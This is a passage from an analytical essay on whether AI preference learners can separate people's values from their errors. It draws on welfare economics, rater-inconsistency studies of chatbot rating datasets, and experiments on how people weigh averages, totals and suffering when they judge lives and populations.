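Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who defends a cautious form of purification, agrees that there is no inner agent but denies that purification needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to conclude that Joe would rather have the fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in "On the Econ within", replied by adding to the story. Joe also values small pleasures and thinks life should leave some room for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might equally regret having to eat the fruit if he were in the cafeteria with too little money for cake. Hausman has to explain why Joe's judgment at the mirror should overrule his judgment at the counter. Asking Joe which judgment reflects his true self may not help, because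 his answer could also depend on where he is.

A later defence of purification no longer relies on any claim about how people reason. It defines a person's purified preferences as the ones they would have if their beliefs, intentions and preferences were made consistent with as few changes as possible. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit and knows that the choice is his, he is inconsistent unless he also intends to choose fruit. Replacing his intention to take the cake with one to take the fruit would make him consistent. Defenders add that such preferences are only evidence of what is good for Joe, so it does not matter much that he doesn't actually have them.

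This version answers the objection about the inner agent, since consistency is a relation between attitudes, not a product of some hidden process. But people can often become consistent in several ways, so it does not guarantee a single answer. Joe, for example, could also give up the belief that staying healthy rules out an occasional slice of cake. Defenders acknowledge this problem but have yet to define what counts as the smallest change.

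The statistician Leonard Savage had the same difficulty with his own choices, in a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised. It involves two decisions:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Savage, like many people, at first preferred the certain $500,000 in the first decision and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. These preferences conflict with expected utility theory, which he had helped to develop. He imagined both decisions as lotteries with 100 tickets and saw that his choice affected only 11 tickets, the same ones in both decisions. He then changed his second answer and wrote that he had corrected an error. But he could have become consistent by changing his first answer instead, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either change.

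There may therefore still be no unique answer. In the life ratings, someone may believe that every good year makes a life better and still rate the longer life lower. They could remove the inconsistency by raising the rating or by giving up the belief. A learner that requires only consistency has no basis for choosing between the two.

### Ranking options only where choices agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose judging people's welfare by their choices alone, without trying to work out the preferences behind them. Bernheim motivates this approach in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) with much the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann later described, including the possibility that people always pick what is worst for them.

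More ordinary accounts of people's choices can also conflict. Suppose someone gives today's pleasure a weight of 1 and the pleasure of each of the next three days a weight of about 0.5. They may really care about all four days equally, with temptation making them overvalue today. Or their concern may halve with each day of delay, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, with anxiety making them overvalue the last two days. Both accounts predict the same choices but differ on which choices are mistakes.

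Bernheim and Rangel rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They describe each choice situation by the set of available options, X, and an *ancillary condition*, d. An ancillary condition is a feature, such as the position of food on a counter, that may affect the choice but that the evaluator considers irrelevant to which option is better. If C(X, d) stands for what the person chooses, then

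x P\* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which both x and y are available

where x P\* y means that x ranks above y. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, neither ranks above the other. Joe's cake and fruit therefore remain unranked.

To apply this to lives, suppose that people favour the higher average when they see lives one at a time and the higher total when they see them side by side. Consider three lives:

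- **Short:** 60 wonderful years worth 10 each, for a total of 600 and an average of 10.
- **Long:** the same 60 years and 5 mild ones worth 4 each, for a total of 620 and an average of about 9.5.
- **Mild:** 60 years worth 4 each, for a total of 240 and an average of 4.

The rule applies to choices, so we also have to assume that rating one life higher than another amounts to choosing it. The way people see the lives is then an ancillary condition.

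| Lives compared | Favoured when seen singly | Favoured when seen side by side | Ranking under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and Mild | Short | Short | Short above Mild |
| Long and Mild | Long | Long | Long above Mild |
| Short and Long | Short | Long | None |

The ratings are invented, but Infante and colleagues describe a real pattern of this kind. For some pairs of options, people choose one when comparing them directly but put a higher price on the other when valuing each separately.

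Bernheim allows an evaluator to exclude some choices, ideally with evidence that the person got the facts wrong. If people who saw the lives singly had misread their lengths, we could drop those ratings, and Long would rank above Short. Without such evidence, either set of ratings could seem suspect. People who see the lives singly may forget about length, but people who see them side by side may give a small difference in length too much weight. Bernheim makes a similar point about self-control. People who choose a day in advance may judge better than they would in the moment, or they may fail to appreciate how enjoyable the reward will be.

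The rule never overrules a choice that the evaluator has kept, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs. But its rankings also reflect any habit that people follow in every situation. If people favoured the higher average even when they saw the lives side by side, Short would rank above Long, whether averaging was a value or an error. The rule removes the need to decide between the two only when people are inconsistent.

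The rule also leaves many pairs unranked, because a single exception removes a ranking. In the noisy-rational model, people sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, so with enough repetitions the rule would rank neither answer above the other. To use it on data from human raters, a designer would have to decide how many exceptions to ignore. In one standard model of people who overvalue the present, the rule can even fail to rank a plan with more consumption in every period above a plan with less, because a suitable series of offers could lead someone to take the smaller plan.

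### Ratings that express no settled preference

The same doubt applies to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether a rating expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on Philip Converse's survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave almost random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart, because they had no opinion on it.

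Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from no preference to a genuine one. To find where a rating falls, a developer can check whether the rater answers similarly at a later time, with different wording, with the options reordered, or on another question about the same value. These checks can miss differences in interpretation, because one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean comforting.

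The researchers looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange with the same model two scores at least 15 points apart, and they classified each case by hand.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
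| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement problem | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

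These numbers do not show how common each kind is among all ratings, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on their judgment of what people could plausibly have a preference about. For instance, they assumed that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting, and put all 18 cases with such content in the first group. How often PRISM raters were inconsistent is also unclear, because the main text reports gaps of at least 15 points in about 20% of similar pairs, but an appendix puts the figure near 55%.

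The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each person's ratings of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The researchers had only three pairs of equivalent prompts, so the percentage could be quite different for other topics.

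They also report that the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts when they removed the more inconsistent annotators. To imitate the small groups that developers often use, they repeatedly drew five annotators at random and recorded the majority verdict. The verdict differed from that of groups drawn from all annotators for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They do not explain how they got 18.6% from these counts.

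Ghafouri and colleagues also use "inconsistent" in a different sense. They measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who thinks that some privacy prompts are harmless and others terrible could count as inconsistent while having clear and stable views. The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half raises the dataset's average harm rating. The result is good evidence that verdicts depend on whose ratings developers keep, but weaker evidence that the excluded annotators had no preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding them would produce a better model.

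Checking whether raters give the same answer twice is cheap. In one example, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project adds $250. Such checks could help a developer discard ratings of greetings, but they would not settle whether averaging is an error, since someone who always averages would pass them. Someone who switches from averaging to adding up totals when the lives appear side by side seems to be forming a preference on the spot, and better questions might not uncover a more basic one.

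### Preferences as evidence instead of the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that people construct preferences from more basic values and reasons, so developers should not make those preferences the target of alignment. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health and enjoyment, then weighs these evaluations against each other, if possible, and decides. The weighing depends on the context and may leave some options unranked. A single reward function leaves this out because it assumes that every value can be traded against every other.

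They propose that developers align a system with standards suited to its role, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard would be that of a good assistant, who learns what a user prefers but also notices when a choice is hard. If someone has to choose between staying in a democracy at the risk of severe poverty and moving to a richer country without political freedom, the assistant explains the options and does not pretend to know which is best.

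Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would want it for themselves, so their ratings are evidence about how to apply a standard. This distinction matters when what people want differs from what the standard requires. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories and still think on reflection that it should not.

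On this view, a learner could treat the ratings as evidence that people care about both how good the years of a life are and how many there are, without deciding whether people really value the life's average or its total. An assistant helping one patient could explain how a treatment would affect each and let the patient weigh them. This works less well when nobody is available to weigh them, as with the unconscious patient. The approach also requires people to agree on what a good assistant does, and they may disagree about this for the same reasons they disagree about the lives.

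### When a system has to act

An economist evaluating a policy can leave options unranked more easily than a system that has to choose one. The cafeteria director must put something at the front of the counter. A health programme that offers people five extra mild years either goes ahead or doesn't, and if it doesn't, everyone gets the shorter life. A reward model ranks any two answers unless their scores are equal.

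When there is no ranking, a designer can program a system to ask the user, follow a default or choose at random. Asking does not help if the answer depends on how the system phrases the question. A default favours one option, and someone has to decide which. Choosing at random limits the worst expected loss, as it did with Anna's drinks, but it would be an odd way to decide on a medical treatment.

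Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use, which they call *regularisation*, for the methods they criticise. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign a single address to someone with two homes. This makes the data usable, but it doesn't establish where the person really lives. Similarly, a doctor could adjust a patient's inconsistent answers to fit a model without claiming that the result is what the patient truly prefers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker sometimes defend their method on similar grounds. They admit that the existence of true preferences is controversial, but say that their assumptions are the best they can think of when someone has to decide.

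A designer could likewise score lives by their total and say openly that this was a choice, not a discovery about people's values. But calling the choice regularisation does not change its consequences. The unconscious patient goes untreated if the doctor keeps the double weight on losses, and otherwise receives a treatment they would have refused.

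## How people weigh good and bad when they judge lives and populations

Whether to correct a habit such as averaging matters only if people have it. Psychologists have looked for averaging since the 1960s, first in judgments of character and later in judgments of whole lives and populations. Their experiments show how people answer particular questions. It is harder to establish what those answers reveal about people's values, though a few of the experiments provide some evidence.

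### Averaging in judgments of character

In 1965 the psychologist Norman Anderson tested whether people average or add traits when they judge a person. He gave people short lists of adjectives and asked how much they would like a person who fitted each list. Some lists had two very favourable adjectives, and others had two mildly favourable ones as well. If people add, the longer lists should be rated higher, because each extra adjective counts in the person's favour. But people rated them slightly lower. Adding two mildly unfavourable adjectives to very unfavourable ones made the person seem slightly less bad.

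One result looked more like adding: people gave four very favourable adjectives a higher rating than two, although the average was the same. Anderson explained this by assuming that people begin with a neutral impression and average it with what they read:

rating = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Each s is how favourable an item is and each w is how much it counts, with s₀ and w₀ the corresponding values for the initial impression. Suppose all the weights are 1, the initial impression is 50, a very favourable adjective is worth 90 and a mildly favourable one 60. Two very favourable adjectives then give a rating of 77, four give 82, and two very favourable plus two mildly favourable give 70. Someone who averages can therefore rate a person higher when more very favourable adjectives are added, but lower when mildly favourable ones are added.

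Later work supported Anderson. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, a report on how people draw conclusions from evidence, ranks averaging as one of the two best-supported findings about human judgment. Averaging evidence can be a clear mistake. If two independent clues would separately raise the probability of a conclusion from 50% to 90% and from 50% to 60%, together they raise it to about 93%. Averaging the two results gives 75%.

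For other questions, averaging is reasonable. *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation* describes an experiment in which people rated the economic status of sets of incomes. They gave higher ratings to sets with a higher sum when the incomes belonged to one person or family, and to sets with a higher mean when the same incomes belonged to different members of a group. Both answers make sense, since a family can pool its earnings, but a group does not become more prosperous in the usual sense when a poor member joins. The experiment shows that a person can use both rules, depending on how they interpret the question.

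Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked people to rate the overall morality of pairs of bad acts, such as pocketing a tip meant for a waitress and poisoning a neighbour's dog. The ratings depended on how much the two acts differed in badness as well as on their average badness, so neither adding nor averaging with constant weights could explain them.

### Extra years at the end of a life

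*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* reports the three studies that produced the life ratings at the start of this discussion. The studies also found the reverse for terrible lives, which people rated as more desirable when they continued for some additional, moderately bad years than when they ended abruptly. The researchers called this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps. They named the effect for happy lives after James Dean, the actor who died at 24.

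Adding up the value of each year cannot explain either effect if people accept that the extra years are mildly good in one case and bad in the other. Averaging explains both, but not completely. The effects were weaker when the researchers put the milder years in the middle of a life instead of at the end. A simple average would change by the same amount either way, so people seem to give the ending extra weight.

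In the earlier example, adding 5 mild years to 60 wonderful ones lowered a life's simple average from 10 to about 9.5. If the last five years count three times as much as the others, the weighted average falls to 8.8 when the mild years come last but only to 9.6 when they come in the middle. The numbers are invented, but they show that "people value the average year" is too simple a description even of these ratings. Some people may think that a life should end well, which is a different value from wanting a high average.

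Psychologists often cite these studies, but no one appears to have published a direct replication. The findings fit Anderson's results and much research on how people remember pleasant and painful episodes, where the final moments also count heavily. That research makes the effect more credible, but the episodes last only minutes or hours, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for whole lives.

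### How much happiness outweighs suffering

Birnbaum also studied negativity weighting. In 1974 he and Dwight Riskey found that people judged someone who had done two highly immoral things to be immoral, even if that person had done many more highly moral things. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, looked for a similar pattern in judgments about happiness and suffering, using nine online experiments with American participants. Their abstract reports 5,776 participants, but the recruitment figures for each experiment add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions.

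In Study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, with a feeling like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with a feeling like being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for the world to exist than not. The average answer was 75.6%. A second group imagined a world where everyone alternated between the two feelings, and on average they said everyone would have to be happy 75.0% of the time.

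It is tempting to conclude that people count suffering about three times as heavily as happiness. But suppose that participants add up the good and the bad, and that p is the share of happy people at which the two balance. Then

p × h = (1 − p) × w × s

where h is how intense the happiness seems, s is how intense the suffering seems, and w is the extra moral weight on suffering. Rearranging gives

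w × s / h = p / (1 − p)

With p at 0.756, the right-hand side is about 3.1. The answer determines only the product on the left. Participants might give suffering three times the weight of happiness, or they might weight both equally and think that torture is three times as intense as falling in love. The second possibility is quite plausible.

Study 1b introduced a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable, with −1 and +1 for very mild feelings. Caviola and colleagues varied whether the happy and the unhappy people felt mild or extreme emotions. The last column of the table shows the answer someone would give if they took the scale literally, added up the scores, and weighed happiness and suffering equally.

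| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share required by equal weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | Just over 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | Just over 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | About 1% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | Just over 50% |

Participants required more happy people when the suffering was extreme or the happiness was mild, but they adjusted their answers far less than the scale implies. Taken literally, the scale's numbers imply that suffering counts about 160 times as much as happiness in the third row and about a twentieth as much in the second. The four answers roughly fit a single weight of between 2 and 3 only if participants considered mild feelings more than half as intense as extreme ones. They probably did not use the scale as its numbers suggest.

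Caviola and colleagues also predicted that people would require more happiness when both feelings were extreme than when both were mild. The averages were 72% for extreme feelings and 65% for mild ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Equal intensity and moral weight

Study 1c was an attempt to separate intensity from moral weight. The researchers told participants that the happy and unhappy experiences were equally intense. They added that the people in this world agreed, and considered an hour of each neutral overall and slightly more happiness than unhappiness better than nothing. They excluded four participants who would not accept this. In the equation, s now equals h, so p / (1 − p) should give the moral weight w by itself.

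On average, participants wanted 61.8% of people to be happy, or each person to be happy 60.4% of the time. These figures imply that they gave unhappiness about 1.6 or 1.5 times as much weight as happiness, respectively. The result was the same among the 83% who said afterwards that they had assumed happiness and unhappiness were equally intense.

Most of the fall from about 75% in Study 1a to about 61% in Study 1c may come from the change from extreme to mild experiences, so the fall does not measure how much of the original answer came from perceived intensity. Study 1c used mild experiences because the researchers thought people could more easily imagine mild happiness and mild suffering as equally intense. The closest comparison to Study 1c is the last row of the table, where both feelings were mild but nobody had told participants they were equally intense, and the average was 65%. Study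 1c also does not show how much weight people would give to torture if they accepted that some happiness was just as intense.

Participants also disagreed widely, which the average doesn't show. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as equal weighing requires. Since the overall average was about 61%, the others must have averaged about 67%, which gives suffering roughly twice the weight. Few people may hold the 1.5-to-1 view that the average suggests.

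This was one of the criticisms when two experts assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Bruers, Treich and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the first expert rated the paper highly and the second was moderately favourable. The second, an anonymous economist, called it a statistical fallacy to turn an average of different moral positions into a statement about what "people believe". The criticism is fair for the headline ratio, although Caviola and colleagues do say that many participants weighed happiness and suffering equally.

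The first evaluator, Stijn Bruers, questioned whether the answers show any extra weight on suffering. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) writes that some of the results seem contradictory and that the paper does not address one possible explanation. Reinstein, who manages the evaluations, quotes the details. Participants were asked when a world would be "overall positive", but not when it would be "overall negative". Someone might call a world positive only if at least 60% of its people were happy, negative only if at least 60% were unhappy, and be unable to say for anything in between. This person would answer 60% in Study 1c while giving happiness and suffering equal weight.

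This reading is less natural because "positive" in the original question meant that it is better for the world to exist than not. But asking the question both ways would be an easy test, and until someone runs that test, Study 1c is only moderate evidence that people give suffering more moral weight.

### Adding one happy or unhappy person

The asymmetry disappears when people are asked a different question. In Study 2a, 157 participants imagined a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They then rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no change. Adding someone at +100 got an average rating of 5.06, and adding someone at −100 got 3.08. These averages are 1.06 above and 0.92 below the midpoint, and the difference between those distances could easily be due to chance.

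Some philosophers think that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, while creating a miserable one is bad. Participants, however, thought that creating a happy person was good. They even rated adding a person with a neutral life as a slight improvement, with an average of 4.23. After adjusting for this, they still rated adding a happy person as good to the same degree that they rated adding a miserable person as bad.

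Study 2b repeated the test, but different people judged the addition of a happy person and the addition of an unhappy person. Half of the participants started with an empty world and half with a world of 10 billion neutral people. In the empty world, adding the happy person raised the rating by 1.64 and adding the unhappy person lowered it by 1.62. In the world of 10 billion, the happy person raised it by 0.74 and the unhappy person lowered it by 0.86. Participants could say that the question made no sense or that they did not know, but fewer than 2% did.

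Someone who judges a population by its total happiness should value one more happy person equally in an empty world and in a world of 10 billion. The difference should be large for someone who judges by average happiness, because the first person in an empty world sets the average, while one more person among 10 billion barely changes it. The ratings fall between these predictions.

To explain why suffering counted for more in Studies 1a to 1c but not here, Caviola and colleagues suggest that people apply a stricter standard when they judge a whole world than when they judge a change to it. Bruers's explanation, which treats the weighing as equal in both sets of studies, would also fit. A less interesting possibility is that a seven-point scale is too coarse to show the difference. Someone who thinks a life of torture is three times as bad as a life of bliss is good could still rate the first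 "worse" and the second "better", each one or two steps from the middle. The anonymous evaluator also doubted whether some of the studies were large enough to support a finding of no difference, and the researchers had chosen the sample sizes here by rough approximation.

Asking people about actions shifts their answers in the other direction. In a pilot study, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant would push it only if there were at least 1,000 happy people, or 100 for each one who suffers. Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman had earlier asked 14 people about giving one person a minute of intense pain so that another could have intense pleasure. Nobody would do it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. But people may object to causing pain even when they think the result is good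 overall, so these ratios do not measure how bad they think suffering is.

The apparent weight on suffering ranges from 1 to 100 or more, depending on the question. These experiments support the claim that people often answer as if suffering counts for more, but they do not support any particular weight.

### Larger populations and happier ones

The remaining four experiments concern averages and totals. In Study 3a, 789 participants chose between two civilisations that differed only in size, one with ten times as many people as the other. Either everyone in both civilisations was happy or everyone was unhappy. Afterwards, all participants compared civilisations whose people had neutral lives. The researchers told participants that there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources and several Earth-like planets were available. In the table, ratings above 4 favour the larger civilisation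 and ratings below 4 favour the smaller.

| People in the two civilisations | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

Someone who cares only about averages would be indifferent in every case. Participants generally preferred fewer unhappy people and, when populations were smaller, a larger number of happy people. Caviola and colleagues conclude that as populations grow, people become less sensitive to additional happiness and more sensitive to additional suffering.

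The neutral column suggests a simpler explanation for this trend. Participants liked very large civilisations less whatever the quality of life, perhaps because they still worried about crowding, as several said in their comments. Relative to the neutral ratings, the preference for more happy people falls from 0.47 to 0.23 points, and the preference for fewer unhappy people from 1.61 to 1.16. Participants still reacted more strongly to unhappy populations at every size, but they were not told that the happiness and suffering were equally intense, so this could again reflect how intense they thought each was.

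In Study 3b, participants compared two civilisations with the same total happiness but different averages. For example, one had 4,000 people at +60 and the other had 6,000 at +40, a total of 240,000 each. Participants strongly preferred the higher average, with a mean rating of 2.28 on a scale where 1 was the strongest preference for it. In the unhappy version, they had about as strong a preference for 6,000 people at −40 over 4,000 at −60.

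Only 47% of participants correctly said that the totals were equal. About a third of those in the happy version and a quarter of those in the unhappy version could calculate the totals. The anonymous evaluator asked whether such answers expressed moral intuitions or were close to random. Random answers would not have favoured one side so consistently, and the preference was the same among participants who got all the questions right. Many of the others may have been unaware of the total, so their choices do not show that they considered and rejected it.

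Study 3c tested whether people favour higher average or higher total happiness when the two conflict. In the happy version, one civilisation always had 1,000 people at +100, and the other had more people at a lower level. In the unhappy version, the levels were negative. The researchers told some participants to answer quickly and follow their gut reaction, and others to "think long and hard about the answer" and not follow their first reaction blindly. In the table, ratings below 4 favour the civilisation with the better average, and ratings above 4 favour the one with the better total.

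| The other civilisation | Happy, gut reaction | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, gut reaction | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at ±90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 people at ±70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 people at ±50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million people at ±50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion people at ±50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

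Participants accepted slightly lower average happiness in return for many more happy people, but not much lower average happiness. They tended to prefer 1,000 people at +100 to a billion people at +50, even though the billion have 500,000 times the total happiness. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have a minimum acceptable average, and that adding more people can't make up for falling below it.

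Reflection moved every rating towards totals, usually by about half a point, and explained about 2% of the variation in answers. There was no group without instructions, so we can't tell how much of this came from encouraging people to reflect and how much from telling the others not to. Also, 159 of the 622 participants failed a question about what 0 meant on the happiness scale, and 96 of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded all 159, but found the same pattern when they included them.

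### Adding suffering people to a miserable world

Someone who adds up welfare could still have some of these preferences if they didn't take the scale literally. For instance, if a person at −60 suffers more than one and a half times as much as a person at −40, the smaller civilisation in Study 3b contains more suffering. This explanation is less plausible for Study 3d, which compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that had 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −10, −50 or −90. On any additive view, the second is worse as long as the extra lives are bad, and participants had to accept that lives below zero are not worth living before they could continue.

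They preferred the larger civilisation anyway. The table uses the same scoring as before, with ratings below 4 in favour of the better average.

| Level of the extra 1,000 people | Happy, gut reaction | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, gut reaction | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| ±50 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| ±90 | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

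Participants tended to think it better to add 1,000 people even when the new people were at −90, close to the worst suffering imaginable. Adding them raises the average from −100 to −95 but nearly doubles the total suffering. In the happy version, participants tended to think a world of blissful people was better without another 1,000 people at +10, even though those lives were worth living. The happy version matches the James Dean effect, with people in place of years, and the unhappy version matches the Solzhenitsyn effect.

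Reflection again moved the ratings towards totals, but not very far. Taken separately, the change was statistically significant for happy populations but not for unhappy ones. Participants who reflected were close to neutral about the happy populations, averaging 3.91 over the three questions, but still clearly favoured the better average for the unhappy ones, at 3.03. Only a minority followed either rule strictly. With the extra people at ±10, for example, 40% chose the most extreme rating in favour of the average and 7% chose the most extreme rating in favour of the total.

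The researchers then asked whether, in general, it is good or bad for new unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the current average. Participants said it was bad, with a mean rating of 3.31 where 4 was neutral. Those in the happy version said it was good for new happy people to exist even if they were less happy than average. In the unhappy version, 35% of participants supported totals in general but averages in the particular cases, compared with 27% in the happy version.

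This conflict within the same person's answers is the best evidence in these experiments that averaging is sometimes a mistake by a person's own standards, but it is not conclusive. As Caviola and colleagues point out, the particular cases asked people to compare two separate civilisations, not to add anyone to an existing one. A participant could think both that each new life of suffering is bad and that a civilisation is better if some of its people suffer less. And if the two answers do conflict, the participant could give up either one.

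An explanation of how people reach the averaging answer might help to decide. Caviola and colleagues offer three, which they did not test:

- In some questions, the average is simply easier to see. In Study 3c, for instance, participants could read it off the page but had to multiply to get the total.
- People often respond to proportions instead of absolute numbers. In an earlier experiment by Daniel Bartels, they preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, and this preference weakened when they reflected.
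- People may replace the question of how good a population is with the easier question of how good it would be to live one life with the same mixture of happiness and suffering. The size of the population then drops out.

Each of these explanations would give some reason to distrust the answers, because people would be overlooking the total rather than judging it unimportant. But the first explanation depends on how the researchers presented the numbers. Caviola and colleagues accept that people might intuitively favour totals if the totals were easier to see, in which case reflection might move them away from totals.

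### From answers to values

The anonymous evaluator objected more basically, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), that the experiments consider only happiness and suffering and so leave out important parts of human flourishing. Participants who rejected the experiments' assumptions, perhaps for good reasons, could not continue in most of the later studies. Participants had no experience of choosing between populations, and the evaluator thought their answers could reflect social norms, or what they considered appropriate, instead of intuitions. These problems affect the absolute ratings more than the differences between groups, such as the effect of reflection, because they apply to every group alike.

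Caviola and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that people might think Van Gogh's life was worth living because of what he achieved, even if it held more suffering than enjoyment. They describe their work as purely descriptive and warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from ordinary people's intuitions, which can be inconsistent and can change on reflection. They also say they are not claiming that totals are the more rational standard.

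They are less cautious when they suggest that many people, especially after careful reflection, may support a broadly totalist position. Their evidence shows only that a prompt to reflect moved people part of the way towards totals, in questions where totals took more effort to work out. Most of those who reflected in Study 3d still did not favour the better total. Reinstein recommends repeating the surveys with different wording and in other countries, and had found no follow-up studies when he wrote about the evaluations.

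Bruers proposes a harder test, in which people learn what their answers imply and then choose again with more options available. A participant who had approved of adding the 1,000 people at −90 would learn that the same reasoning supports adding any number of them. If they then withdrew their answer, that would be much stronger evidence of a mistake than a half-point shift after being told to think. An answer they kept would be harder to correct, because they would have seen the implication and accepted it.

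## What a learner concludes about averaging and negativity weighting

If people average when they rate lives and give suffering extra weight when they judge worlds, a system that learns from their answers must treat each habit as a value or as an error. Two small calculations show how much the system's conclusions can depend on that choice. Both use invented examples in which raters apply their rules exactly, as real people do not.

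### Two lives and one set of ratings

Life A lasts 30 years, each with a pleasantness of +9. Life B has the same 30 years followed by five more at +5. A's pleasantness sums to 270 and averages 9 per year, while B's sums to 295 and averages about 8.43.

Suppose a rater gives every life a rating of S/n. A then gets the higher rating. Valuing the average and misjudging the sum are only the two extreme explanations, and many others lie between them. For any number a from 0 to 1, the rater's reward function could be

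value = S / n^a

with a planner that wrongly divides this value by n^(1 − a). The rating is then

(S / n^a) / n^(1 − a) = S / n

All these explanations predict the same rating for every life because a cancels out. At a = 0, the rater values the sum, and dividing by length is entirely a mistake. At a = 1, the rater values the average and makes no mistake. The table shows what the two lives are worth under five of the explanations.

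| a | Value of A | Value of B | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 295 | B |
| 0.25 | 115.4 | 121.3 | B |
| 0.5 | 49.3 | 49.9 | B |
| 0.75 | 21.1 | 20.5 | A |
| 1 | 9 | 8.43 | A |

B is better when 295/35^a is greater than 270/30^a, which is true if a is below ln(295/270) / ln(35/30), or about 0.57. Above that value, A is better. Ratings of other lives would not help estimate a, since the predicted rating for each is also S/n.

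The explanations in the middle are odd. At a = 0.5, for example, the rater values the sum divided by the square root of the length, then mistakenly divides by that square root again, which happens to give the average. A preference for simplicity would probably count against such explanations, because each needs an extra number to specify a, but it would not decide between the two ends.

### A world that is 70% happy

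In the second example, some people in a world are happy, the rest are unhappy, and the two feelings are in fact equally intense. Raters say that the world is better than nothing only if more than 75.6% of its people are happy, which is the average threshold Caviola and colleagues found for extreme feelings. A threshold of p implies that suffering counts p/(1 − p) times as much as happiness, or about 3.1 times as much here.

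As before, the answers determine only a product, here m × e = 3.1, where m is the moral weight that raters give to suffering and e is how many times they exaggerate its intensity. If we remove the exaggeration and count each happy person as +1, a world that is 70% happy has a score per person of

0.7 − 0.3 × m

| Moral weight (m) | Exaggeration (e) | Score of the 70% world |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 | −0.23 |
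| 1.6 | 1.94 | +0.22 |
| 1 | 3.1 | +0.40 |

The world is worse than nothing in the first row and better than nothing in the other two. The verdict changes when m is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The middle row's weight of 1.6 corresponds to the break-even share of 61.8% for mild, equally intense feelings, so it is only a guess about how people would weigh extreme ones.

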